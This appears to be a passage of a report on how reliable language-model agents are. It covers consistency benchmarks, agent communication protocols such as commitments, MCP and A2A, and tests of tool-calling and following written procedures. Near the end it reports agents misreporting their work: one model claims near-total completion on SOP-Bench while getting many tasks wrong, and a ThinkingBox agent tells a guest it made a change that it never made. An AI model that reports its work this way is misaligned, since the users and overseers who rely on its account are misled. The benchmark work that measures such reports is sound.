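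Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to more capable models knowing more ways to approach a task. Another likely reason is that weak agents fail consistently, which raises their consistency score. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, four agents tie for the highest outcome consistency, at 0.84. Three of them answered between 68.5% and 79.2% of the questions correctly, while the fourth, Claude 3 Haiku, answered 12.9% correctly.

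### Has reliability improved only a little?

The study's main conclusion is that 24 months of rising accuracy brought only "small improvements in reliability". Comparing the oldest model in the study with one of the newest shows the basis for this conclusion. The figures are averages over both tests.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 71.1% |
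| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Safety (not in the overall score) | 0.77 | 0.98 |

The overall score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, so it reveals little about how each one changed. Its rise of 0.15 came mostly from predictability, which nearly doubled. Robustness, which had little room to improve, rose slightly, and consistency did not change. The other agents show a similar pattern. Average predictability is 0.25 higher among the five most accurate agents than among the five least accurate, while consistency and robustness are each about 0.05 higher.

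The gain in predictability is also less impressive than it looks, because the group's score on the dashboard is the Brier score, which depends heavily on accuracy. An agent that always claimed to be 90% confident would score 0.32 at Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy and 0.76 at GPT-5.5's, without having any better idea of when it is wrong. That increase is slightly larger than the real one. Discrimination is a better test of whether an agent can tell its good answers from its bad ones. It rose from 0.57 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance, but the most accurate agent in the study scored only 0.54. Developers can't yet rely on an agent's own confidence to identify doubtful cases that a person should review.

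Consistency scores can hide real progress. On the airline tasks, Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.761. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 79.5% and a consistency of 0.829. The consistency scores differ only slightly because GPT-5.5 succeeded as often as Claude 3 Haiku failed, and the formula treats success and failure alike.

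These figures are enough to work out how many tasks each agent solved in every run. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% corresponds to 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of each of the 26 tasks. The paper describes five runs per task, but no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that percentage. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9, so an average of 0.829 means that GPT-5.5 had the same result in all three runs on 21 tasks and mixed results on five. To reach 62 successes, it must have solved 18 or 19 tasks all three times, a pass^3 of about 70%. The same calculation for Claude 3 Haiku gives one to three tasks.

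For a company that needs every request handled correctly, going from at most three dependable tasks to at least 18 is a very large improvement. The study's conclusion holds for its definition of reliability, which is regular behavior regardless of success, but it does not mean that newer agents are hardly more dependable. GPT-5.5 still had mixed results on about a fifth of these tasks, and its outcome consistency on GAIA was only 0.60. Both findings come from two tests with one harness each, and other harnesses could give different results.

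### ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a much larger experiment. Agents attempted 100 everyday tasks, such as checking a bill or planning a trip, that required working through a folder of messy and sometimes outdated files. The November preprint covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts, and a December revision extended this to 19 models and 84,600 attempts. Nearly every model ran in five harnesses and at three effort settings, with three attempts at each task in each combination. An attempt passed only if it met every requirement on the task's checklist.

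Overall, 42.9% of attempts passed. When attempts were grouped in threes under the same conditions, all three passed in 26.5% of groups, none passed in 40.1%, and results were mixed in the remaining 33.4%.

The table shows seven of the models. Its last column is pass^3 divided by pass@1, the share of a model's successes that came from groups in which all three attempts passed.

| Model | One attempt | All three attempts | Successes from all-pass groups |
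|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 49% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% |

The stronger models were also better at repeating a success. When GPT-6 Astra passed a task once, it passed on both other attempts 78% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-6 Luna. This measure doesn't count repeated failures as consistency, which probably explains why the pattern differs from the Princeton finding about larger models.

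Strict marking partly explains the low scores. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant for dinner and name the files it used. It chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220. In 518 attempts, it failed solely because it did not name all the required files. The request asked for those files, so the omissions were real, but few users would count an attempt that chose the right restaurant as a failure.

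The grading probably added some inconsistency. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models under test, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. In a sample of individual checklist decisions, its verdict differed from that of human annotators about 10% of the time, and the annotators overturned 16 of the 80 failures. A typical task has seven or eight such decisions, and a single failed one fails the attempt, so inconsistent grading can give three equally good answers different results.

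Among the attempts that met all the correctness requirements, 11.2% broke a safety requirement. Some safety requirements apply to the messages an agent writes. For example, a message must leave out private details and must not offer an appointment that clashes with the user's schedule. Retrying until the main task succeeds would not catch such an error.

The harness mattered about as much as the choice between leading models. Among the five highest-scoring models, the typical spread was 7.9 points between models in the same harness and 9.6 points between harnesses for the same model. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in Hermes, an open-source harness, but only 53.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code. A higher effort setting usually helped. GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 50.5% at its lowest setting to 66.4% at its highest, although Gemini 4 Carbon did slightly worse with more effort. A developer who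 changes the harness or the effort setting should therefore repeat the reliability tests, even if the model stays the same.

### The gap between 50% and 80% time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied dependability in terms of task length. They timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and fitted a curve of each model's success rate against the time people needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate.

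METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about an hour, and an 80% chance on tasks of about 15 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. Models now complete much longer tasks, but these figures show that the length of task a model can sometimes complete may grow much faster than the length it can usually complete.

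If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The actual estimate was much lower, at 27 minutes, which suggests that the model failed some fairly short tasks for reasons other than their length. But METR's margins of error were wide, so the exact ratio means little.

Like pass@1, an 80% horizon doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time or fails unpredictably. Finding out still requires running each task repeatedly.

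### Reasoning or similar examples

An agent that succeeds on every run can still fail when the task changes slightly, if its success depends on something in the prompt. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati investigated this in the 2024 paper that Chopra and colleagues cited for the limits of language models' reasoning. The paper is about ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking an action. A ReAct prompt usually includes worked examples of similar tasks, so a good result could come from the reasoning or from the examples.

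The researchers used an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system at a time, to separate the effect of the reasoning in the examples from the effect of the examples' similarity to the task. Many of the tests used AlfWorld, a text-based simulation of a household in which an agent might have to find a mug, clean it and put it on a desk. Moving all the reasoning to the start of the example, instead of spreading it between the actions, made little difference. The content of the reasoning didn't matter much either, and even uninformative text worked about as well. But success dropped sharply when the examples were less like the task, such as when they used synonyms for the objects or showed a different kind of chore.

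Verma and colleagues concluded that the agents' performance depended mostly on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the request. The prompt writer therefore has to anticipate each kind of request and supply a matching example, which removes much of the benefit of an agent that can reason.

The experiment tested models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Unlike current models, they weren't trained to reason before acting, so the result may no longer hold. Only rerunning the same ablation on current models could settle that. The experiment's design is still useful because it tests an explanation for success that repeated runs of an unchanged prompt can't rule out.

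Examples in a prompt can also distort a test simply by overlapping with its tasks. Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline*, an older leaderboard for the airline tasks, dropped all results from one agent setup because that setup's examples included tasks from the test. A developer can make a similar mistake by testing a buyer's agent only on purchases like the one in its prompt. If the example shows the agent accepting a quote, the tests should include quotes that it ought to reject.

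## What a communication protocol requires of an agent

Tests like τ-bench and ShellBench score an agent on whether it completes its own task. An agent that deals with other people's agents must also send messages that they can read, accept and act on. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2019) distinguishes three levels of agreement: how messages encode information, which messages the parties may exchange and when, and what the messages mean. This section uses a finer division into five requirements, because a language model may meet some easily and fail others. The table applies them to the sale of a ball.

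| Requirement | A message that fails it | What can detect the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed syntax | A quote that breaks off before its closing bracket | Any program that reads the format |
| The right fields | A quote with no price, or with "about ten dollars" where the format requires a number | A program with the schema |
| Allowed at this point | An acceptance that the buyer's agent sends before it has received a quote | A program with the protocol and a record of earlier messages |
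| Authority to supply the information | An acceptance in which the buyer's agent changes the price from $10 to $8 | A program, if the protocol states who sets the price |
| Shared meaning | A quote of $10 that the seller intends as the latest market price and the buyer reads as an offer | Judgment, unless the parties have agreed on a definition |

A program can check syntax and fields from the message alone, using a schema that lists the fields and types a message must contain. To check whether a message is allowed at this point, the program also needs the history of the enactment. In the 2019 paper, Chopra and colleagues insist that it should need nothing else. Whether an agent may send a message must depend only on the messages it has already sent and received, not on its private beliefs, later events or messages it hasn't seen. They add that a recipient must always be able to accept a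 legal message. Otherwise, an agent could follow every rule and still send a message that makes no sense to its recipient.

Authority depends on who is speaking. Chopra and colleagues illustrate this with soccer, where a call of "foul" counts if it comes from the referee but changes nothing if it comes from a player. A protocol can record such authority by assigning each piece of information to a role, so that only the seller sets a price. It usually doesn't record the limits that a company places on its agent. Suppose a seller's agent grants a 40% discount that only a manager may approve. The buyer sees an offer that the protocol allows. The seller's software could block it, but only if the company has written the limit as a rule. An instruction to give "reasonable discounts to loyal customers" isn't such a rule, because it leaves the decision to judgment.

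Shared meaning is the hardest requirement to check. A message that uses "quote" in either of the two senses from the 2025 paper on software tools could pass every test of syntax, fields, timing and role. If the agents read the word differently, they would disagree about whether they had a deal. Sending a message that meets all five requirements can still be a bad decision, such as ordering a ball that the buyer's owner doesn't need.

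### Messages defined by beliefs

Researchers were working on shared meaning long before language models existed, starting from speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats speaking as a kind of action. The words "the ball is in stock" may report a fact, answer a question or make a promise, so a message should include its purpose as well as its content.

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), from the early 1990s, put this idea into practice. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes its messages as envelopes. Each has a label for the type of act, such as "ask-if", "tell" or "reply", and names the receiver and the vocabulary used in the content. KQML's designers pictured each agent as a store of knowledge that others could query or add to. But they did not formally define the labels, so two developers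 could easily interpret "tell" differently.

In 2000, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, tried to correct this with its Agent Communication Language, FIPA ACL. The language added labels such as "agree", "refuse" and "request", and defined each by conditions on the agents' beliefs, desires and intentions before and after the message. Roughly, a seller's agent may inform a buyer's agent that a ball is in stock only if it believes this and intends the buyer's agent to believe it too.

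Munindar Singh, who co-wrote the toolsuite paper, objected in the 1990s that nobody can check such conditions in another party's agent. Suppose the seller's agent reports that the ball is in stock, but the shelf is empty. Under the belief-based definition, the agent broke the rule if it knew the shelf was empty, but not if its database was out of date. The buyer receives the same message in both cases and can't inspect the seller's agent to find out which one occurred. The two agents may not even represent beliefs in comparable ways.

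The objection seems even stronger for language models. A developer can read a model's written reasoning but can't be sure it reflects what led to the message. It is also debatable whether anything in the model should be called a belief. Guessing at another agent's beliefs can still help, for example when a buyer is deciding whether to trust a seller. But a protocol needs a test that both sides can apply with the same result, and a guess can't provide that.

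FIPA ACL was also used mainly in academic and defense projects, which Ehtesham and colleagues blame on its complexity and wordy encoding. Chopra and colleagues add that FIPA specified only a few standard conversations, and drew them as diagrams without a formal meaning. A developer therefore could not prove that a standard conversation was free of faults, or have a program check each message against it.

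### Offers, acceptances and public commitments

Singh instead defined messages by the commitments they create between agents. In a commitment, one agent promises something to another, often on a condition. For example, an offer to sell a ball for $10 commits the seller to deliver it if the buyer accepts. The table follows one sale, with invented deadlines.

| Event | What the seller owes the buyer | What the buyer owes the seller |
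|---|---|---|
| The seller offers the ball for $10 | Delivery by Friday, if the buyer accepts | Nothing |
| The buyer accepts | Delivery by Friday | $10 within a week, if the ball arrives by Friday |
| The seller delivers on Thursday | Nothing | $10 within a week |
| The buyer pays | Nothing | Nothing |

If Friday passes without a delivery, the seller has broken its commitment. The buyer's commitment lapses because its condition can no longer be met. This account follows from the messages and the date, not from what either agent believes or intends, so a program can maintain it. Cupid, one of the tools that Chopra and colleagues list, translates rules about commitments into queries on a database of messages.

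The approach has limits. The buyer becomes committed when it sends the acceptance, but the seller doesn't know this until the message arrives, so their records can differ until then. A program also doesn't check whether messages are true. If the seller's agent reports a delivery but the box is empty, the program will still record that the seller has kept its promise.

Someone also has to write the rules for each kind of business. A shop that requires payment in advance needs a different rule for acceptances, and a lender needs rules that define debt and default. Commitments therefore still require judgment about meaning, but people can discuss and make most of those judgments at the design stage instead of leaving them to each agent in the middle of a sale.

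### Rules about information instead of order

Commitments settle what a message means, but the agents also need rules about when they may send it. An information protocol, like the earlier one for quotations, bases these rules on the content of the messages instead of their order. Chopra and colleagues show how much freedom this allows with a smaller protocol called Flexible Purchase, which has only three messages:

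| Message | Sender | Needs | Creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Buyer | Nothing | ID, item |
| Shipment | Seller | ID, item | status |
| Payment | Buyer | ID, item | paid |

An agent with many purchases uses the ID to tell which one a message belongs to. Each agent keeps a record of every message it has sent or received. It may send a new message if the record already contains all the information the message needs and doesn't yet contain any of the information the message creates.

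Once the buyer has sent Request, its record contains an ID and an item, so it may pay immediately or wait for the goods. Once the seller has received Request, it may ship immediately or wait for the money. Neither Payment nor Shipment needs anything that the other creates, so the buyer can send Payment while Shipment is on its way. A protocol with a fixed order would have to put either payment or delivery first, even if the buyer and seller didn't care.

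A complete purchase involves six events, since the parties send and receive each of the three messages. These events can happen in 12 different orders. In six of them, Payment and Shipment are each sent before the other arrives. In one, the goods arrive before the buyer pays. In the other five, the payment arrives before the seller ships, and in two of those five, the seller ships before it receives Request. The seller can do this because Payment repeats the ID and the item, so it has the information it needs even if Payment arrives first.

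Flexible Purchase therefore works on a network that delivers messages out of order. Duplicates are also harmless, because a second copy of a message adds no information. Chopra and colleagues argue that other approaches to specifying protocols can't properly express even this simple purchase.

Information rules can also make two messages mutually exclusive. To prevent a buyer from both accepting and rejecting an offer, a designer can have both messages create the same piece of information, such as "decision". Once the buyer's agent has sent either message, its record contains a decision, and the rules forbid it from sending the other message. This works because a single agent makes the choice and always has a record of what it has sent.

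### How Tango finds a faulty protocol

The same device can produce conflicting values when two agents can use it. Chopra and colleagues give a faulty version of Flexible Purchase in which Shipment creates "paid" instead of "status". Suppose the buyer sends a request and a payment, and the seller receives the request and ships before the payment arrives. The buyer may have recorded that it paid $10, while the seller's Shipment message gives $12. Both agents followed the rules, because neither had a value for "paid" in its own record when it sent its message.

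Tango is a program that checks a protocol for such faults before anyone builds an agent. It tests whether the protocol is safe and live. A protocol is safe if no enactment can produce more than one value for the same piece of information. It is live if every enactment can continue until the parties have created all the information the protocol is meant to produce.

Tango explores the possible sequences of events. Many of them differ only in ways that don't affect the result, so it checks one sequence from each equivalent group. For Flexible Purchase, it reduces the 12 orderings to one and confirms each property in about a millisecond. This reduction matters because the number of possible enactments can grow exponentially with the size of a protocol.

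For the faulty version, Tango reports one sequence that violates safety and another that violates liveness. The safety failure is the conflict over "paid". The liveness failure starts in the same way, but the seller receives the payment before it has shipped. The seller's record then contains a value for "paid", and Shipment may be sent only if that value doesn't exist yet, so the seller can never ship. The protocol also requires a value for "status", but no message creates one, so no purchase can ever be complete.

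The designer has to correct the protocol itself. A more capable model would not help, because both agents had already followed the protocol perfectly. Software that blocks illegal messages would not help either, because it would allow both messages.

A protocol can pass Tango's tests without being sensible. Flexible Purchase is safe and live, but none of its messages contains a price, so the buyer alone decides how much to pay. Chopra and colleagues say that Tango needs to be extended to check what the people behind the agents want from a protocol.

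Liveness also means only that a purchase can finish, so the buyer may still never pay. A seller that has shipped can't tell whether the payment was lost or never sent, and a more reliable network wouldn't solve this problem. The seller's developer has to decide what the agent should do. Chopra and colleagues suggest sending up to five reminders, one a day.

### What MCP leaves to prose

Most developers of language-model agents now work with protocols in a different form. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, connects models to tools such as databases and calendars. The project's announcement of the current version, dated July 28, 2026, reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

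*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, covers syntax and fields thoroughly. The server, the program that offers the tools, publishes a name, description and schema for each one. A weather tool's schema might require a location as text. If a model names a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error. If the model calls a flight-booking tool with a departure date in the past, the server returns a different kind of error that explains the problem, so the model can correct the date and try again.

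The protocol helps much less with judging whether a call makes sense at a given point. Since July, MCP has had no sessions, so a server can't assume that two calls on the same connection belong together. In the specification's shopping example, one tool creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model has to include whenever it adds an item. The developers reported that this works better than hidden session data, because the model can see the identifier and pass it from tool to tool.

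The basket identifier works rather like the ID in Flexible Purchase, since the model can't add an item without one. But the schema for adding an item only requires the identifier to be text, whereas an information protocol would also state that it must come from the tool that creates baskets. The server can reject an identifier that the model invents, but if the model confuses two open baskets, the call is valid and the item ends up in the wrong one.

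Other rules appear only in the description, which is ordinary prose. The specification advises developers to state there how long a basket lasts, for example that "baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity". A server can enforce the limit, but only the model can account for it when planning. The description also explains to the model what a tool does and when to use it, so MCP relies almost entirely on prose to establish shared meaning.

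The specification covers authority in more detail. A server must control access, should check on every call whether the caller is allowed to use a given basket, and may hide tools that the caller doesn't have permission to use. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. These measures control which tools an agent can use, but they don't determine whether its owner would want a particular purchase.

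### What A2A leaves to prose

MCP covers how an agent uses tools, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, covers how one agent delegates work to another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), over 150 organizations back A2A, and in August 2026 it joined the foundation that hosts MCP. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes the version finalized on March 12, 2026.

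A2A standardizes four things. An agent card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A task is a piece of work with an identifier and a history. A message contains text, files, links or structured data, and an artifact is whatever the task produced. Unlike MCP, A2A has explicit rules about timing, because every task is in one of a fixed set of states:

- A task in progress is either submitted or working.
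- An interrupted task is waiting for more input or for authorization.
- A finished task is completed, failed, canceled or rejected.

A ninth value, "unspecified", exists only for technical reasons. An agent that sends a message to a finished task or tries to cancel one gets a specific error. Version 1.0 also enforces rules about replies that earlier software let agents break. An agent must either answer with a single message or open a task and then send updates, and can't mix the two.

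These rules govern the task but not the business the agents are conducting. A2A doesn't define a quote or an acceptance, so agents would send both as message contents. If a buyer's agent accepted an offer it had never received, the exchange could still be valid A2A. "Completed" shows that the other agent considers the work done, but not whether anyone owes money. Two agents could also assign different values to "paid", as in the faulty purchase, without breaking any A2A rule.

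Agent cards also rely on prose, because an agent looking for help reads the descriptions of other agents' skills to decide where to send work. Ghumare calls the sample requests on a card "closer to product copy than to documentation". A2A assumes that agents can't see each other's tools, memory or plans. Singh's objection to belief-based messages started from the same assumption, but A2A doesn't adopt commitments in their place.

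More specialized protocols can fill part of this gap. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, imagine a restaurant's agent that urgently needs ingredients. It reads the stock system through MCP and discusses prices and delivery with suppliers through A2A. Once it has chosen a supplier, it uses the Universal Commerce Protocol for the checkout. Fixed rules for the transaction apply only from checkout, so an agreement the agents reach earlier in conversation has no agreed effect unless they define one.

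### Have developers ignored earlier research?

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2025, NeurIPS) argues that much of the work on groups of language-model agents borrows the vocabulary of multi-agent research but ignores its findings. It warns that the field may waste time on problems that others solved decades ago.

Independent agents can act at any time, so a message may arrive while the recipient is still busy with an earlier one. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that explicitly modeled or discussed such interactions, in a field for which one list includes more than 1,400 papers. In most systems, agents take turns or follow a central program. Chopra and colleagues similarly criticize software that fixes the order of work in advance as too rigid for agents that need to respond to unexpected events. If a buyer sent payment and a seller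 shipped the goods before either heard from the other, such software would treat it as an error.

La Malfa and colleagues' other main complaint about communication is that most systems use natural language for everything. The sentence "a car is coming" may be a piece of information or a warning to get off the road, and the recipient has to work out which. Generating and reading such messages also takes much more computation than exchanging a few structured fields. They recommend structured languages for routine exchanges, and name KQML and FIPA ACL as established examples.

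But Chopra and colleagues regard the same two languages as outdated because they rely on beliefs and intentions. A developer who follows La Malfa and colleagues' general advice would still have to choose between the two schools of earlier research, and Singh's objection is a good reason to choose commitments.

Michael Wooldridge, one of La Malfa's co-authors, returned to the subject in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* (Wooldridge, 2026), a keynote at AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems. His abstract is more favorable to current work, and neither repeats nor contradicts the charge of neglect. In it, he describes a Google DeepMind system for scientific research as organized exactly as the field envisaged decades ago, and asks what lessons three decades of research can offer.

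The criticism also applies less well to the newest protocols than to the papers that La Malfa and colleagues surveyed. An agent using A2A can hand over a long task, disconnect and receive a notification when it is done. But Ghumare warns that the basic call still waits by default until the task finishes or needs input, which can cause a long job to time out.

### Do models that understand language need fewer conventions?

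The main reply to La Malfa and colleagues is that natural language is good enough. KQML and FIPA ACL needed fixed labels because the programs of their time couldn't interpret anything else. An agent built on a language model can ask whether an unclear quote is an offer, and it can handle requests that no standards body foresaw. Everyone also has to learn and adopt fixed conventions, and the complexity of FIPA ACL discouraged many developers.

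La Malfa and colleagues respond mainly with an objection about cost. They cite one method that cut agents' token use by 28% to 73% but required expensive training that doesn't transfer to new tasks. This objection is fairly weak, because the price of running a model can fall for other reasons. Ambiguity is a better objection, because a model can ask for clarification only if it notices that something is unclear. In the quote example, each agent has a sensible reading and so has no reason to ask.

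This matters most when someone may rely on a misunderstanding before the agents discover it. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent can safely use ordinary language to discuss which kind of ball would suit a small child, since they can correct a wrong guess with another message. But when one agent accepts an offer, both sides must derive the same obligations from the acceptance, and so must any ordinary software that acts on it, such as a payment system. Chopra and colleagues go further and see no alternative to specifying meaning explicitly. That seems right for messages that create obligations, but stricter than necessary for the conversation before them.

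Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) classified nine protocols in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* and found two that let agents negotiate the format of their messages while they are running. Agents could use ordinary language to agree on a format, then use that format for routine messages. This is more flexible than a fixed standard, but the agents may misunderstand each other during the negotiation. If they come away with different ideas of what "price" includes, later messages that give a price will be wrong even though they follow the format.

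Sander and colleagues doubt that any single protocol can handle every kind of message while also running efficiently and being easy for any agent to adopt. They expect several protocols to coexist in layers. If so, developers will have to decide how much of each layer to fix in advance and how much to leave to the model.

### Which requirements brittleness threatens

A model's sensitivity to wording does the most harm where a rule exists only as prose. In MCP and A2A, these are mainly the rules about meaning, the order of steps within a transaction and the limits an owner sets on an agent's authority. A developer who rewrites a tool's description without changing its schema might change when agents use the tool. Sensitivity to wording causes much less harm in syntax and fields, because a program can reject a malformed message and the model can try again. But a schema can't catch a mistyped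 quantity if the wrong number is also valid.

A long interaction mainly makes it harder to meet the requirement that a message be allowed at this point, because that depends on everything the agent has sent and received so far. A model that tracks this history itself has a task much like keeping running counts and copying numbers, which caused trouble in earlier experiments. It may also have hundreds of purchases open at once, each at a different stage. A program can handle the thousandth message as easily as the third, because it only has to look up whether the record for that purchase already contains a value for "paid".

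Variation between runs can affect all five requirements, but it is most dangerous after the agent has sent a message. Duplicates are harmless in an information protocol only if they are identical. Suppose a buyer's agent sends a payment of $10, crashes before recording it, and restarts. If the developer has the model decide again, the model may choose to pay $12 or to wait for the goods. If it pays $12, the seller could hold two different values for "paid", even though the protocol's design is safe. The agent should therefore save each message before sending it and, if unsure whether it was sent, resend the saved copy instead of asking the model to write a new one.

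## How well language-model agents keep to formats, procedures and roles

An agent's message format is easy to test, because a program can instantly check a message against a schema. Testing whether an agent follows a written procedure takes more work, because the experimenter has to build a simulated business with its own records. Testing whether an agent stays in its role also requires a second agent for it to talk to.

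### Tool calls when the interface changes

Most of the evidence on format comes from tool calls, which need the right name and the right fields, just as protocol messages do. Under normal conditions, current models rarely get these wrong. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), seven models averaged 97.9% on undisturbed tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen-Plus made no mistakes. The researchers then disturbed one part of the process at a time:

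| What they disturbed | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| The tools' interface | 91.8% |
| The user's intent | 77.3% |
| The runtime environment | 68.8% |
| The data that tools return | 45.5% |

No model reached 60% when tools returned corrupted or incomplete data. Some of these failures may be unavoidable, since an agent can't recover a price the tool never sent. Still, models were far better at choosing a tool and filling in its fields than at handling what the tool returned.

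*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that when a tool call failed or returned nothing, models such as Gemini 3 Flash often repeated it with identical arguments. In one setting with a weak search tool, agents that planned a single step at a time did this in 66.9% of tasks.

Developers also change interfaces after an agent is in use. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tests three such changes on the small model Qwen3.5-9B, using 300 dialogues that each required one tool. Renaming or reordering the parameters lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about two dialogues, which could easily be chance. Outdated examples and marketing language in the descriptions lowered it by 1.3 points. Adding one unneeded tool with a similar description lowered it by 4.7 points.

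Part of the loss comes from the task becoming harder, because each original dialogue offered exactly one tool and the model did not have to choose between tools until the researchers added another. Developers should still expect this loss, because they often connect an agent to many tools at once. In *SOP-Bench*, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on a video-labeling procedure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 37% of the tasks with only the six tools it needed, but on 20.8% when the researchers added 20 others.

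Renaming tools can reduce accuracy more than renaming their parameters, depending on the change. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) reports results on RoTBench, an older test that garbles names to different degrees. At the lighter levels, the test misspells some names or replaces them with random strings. At a heavier level, it can shuffle names among the tools, so that a tool called "cancel order" might have the description of one that tracks parcels. Every model lost the most accuracy at the heaviest levels. An interface whose names contradict its descriptions would confuse people too, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary renaming.

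Format errors are also easy to catch. Chattopadhyay and colleagues made heavier changes to the interface for 200 single requests, and Qwen3.5-9B then failed on 45 that it had handled correctly before. A schema check detected all 45 failures. When the software sent the model a list of its errors and asked for a corrected call, accuracy rose from 58% to 80.5%. Repeating the request without the list barely helped, but the researchers ran the model at temperature zero, where it tends to give the same answer each time. The interface changes caused only five new failures in GPT-4o-mini, an older closed model.

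Errors that a schema check misses are more worrying. After the changes, 11 of the 84 wrong calls on single requests passed the check, as did 22 of the 85 on dialogues. These counts include calls the model would have got wrong without the changes. Some may not be real errors, because the grader required nearly exact text. The researchers inspected 13 failed corrections by other models and found that 11 differed from the reference only in format or phrasing, such as "the office" instead of "Office".

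### Following a written procedure

An agent can fill in every field of a tool call correctly and still make the call too early. *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this error with 167 tools from seven kinds of customer service. An earlier version, *AgentOrca* (2025), explains the method. In one example, a vehicle licensing office may schedule a driving test only after confirming that the applicant is at least 16 and has passed a knowledge test. The agent reads this rule in ordinary prose, while a separate program applies the same rule as code.

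An agent passes a task only if it breaks no rule, leaves the database in the state the program would have produced, and makes every required check before it acts. The last condition rules out lucky guesses. For example, an agent fails if it schedules the test for a qualified applicant without looking up the applicant's age, even though the booking is right.

In the 2025 results, GPT-4o passed 69% of the 663 tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 42%. On the healthcare tasks, the reasoning model o1 passed 92% and GPT-4o 74%. In the later version, which has over 900 tests and covers 18 models, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did well, while many other strong models passed only 30% to 50%.

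Agents did worse when the user tried to talk them out of a rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the healthcare tasks fell to 25%. A seller's agent will face the same pressure from any buyer who would benefit from an exception.

These models are old, and the lead of the reasoning models suggests that current ones would score higher. Amazon's SOP-Bench, a separate test with a similar name, is somewhat more recent and covers models up to the Claude 4.5 generation from late 2025. Nandi and colleagues built its 2,411 tasks from procedures that industry experts had written for work such as patient intake and classifying dangerous goods. Claude Opus 4 had the best average, at 72.4%, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 63.3% in the same harness. A developer who upgrades the model without repeating the tests could therefore make the agent worse.

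Success varied widely between procedures. The best combination of model and harness completed every patient intake correctly but got just under 60% of the checks on business customers right. The number of decisions did not explain the difference, since models averaged 84% on a fraud procedure with 28 steps and 12 decision points but only 28% on a video-labeling procedure with eight steps and two decision points. The video procedure's written instructions are longer and it comes with 26 tools, so either could be the cause.

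On every procedure, Claude Opus 4 reported completing at least 99% of the tasks, but it got about three in ten wrong overall. On content moderation, it reported completing 99% of the tasks but got only 27% right in one of the two harnesses. An agent's report that it has finished a procedure is therefore nearly useless for checking whether it got the right result.

### Valid calls that leave the wrong result

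Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example of an agent reporting a change it has not made. A hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and tells the guest that it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. Anyone who reads only the conversation would think the agent had succeeded.

ThinkingBox runs 507 such tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. The agent works through MCP tools, and a second language model plays a cooperative customer who supplies details only when asked. At the end, a program compares the whole database with the expected result to detect missing or unwanted changes. The agent can use any sequence of steps to reach that result.

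Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models on every task 20 times. The table shows six of them.

| Model | One run | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks failed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
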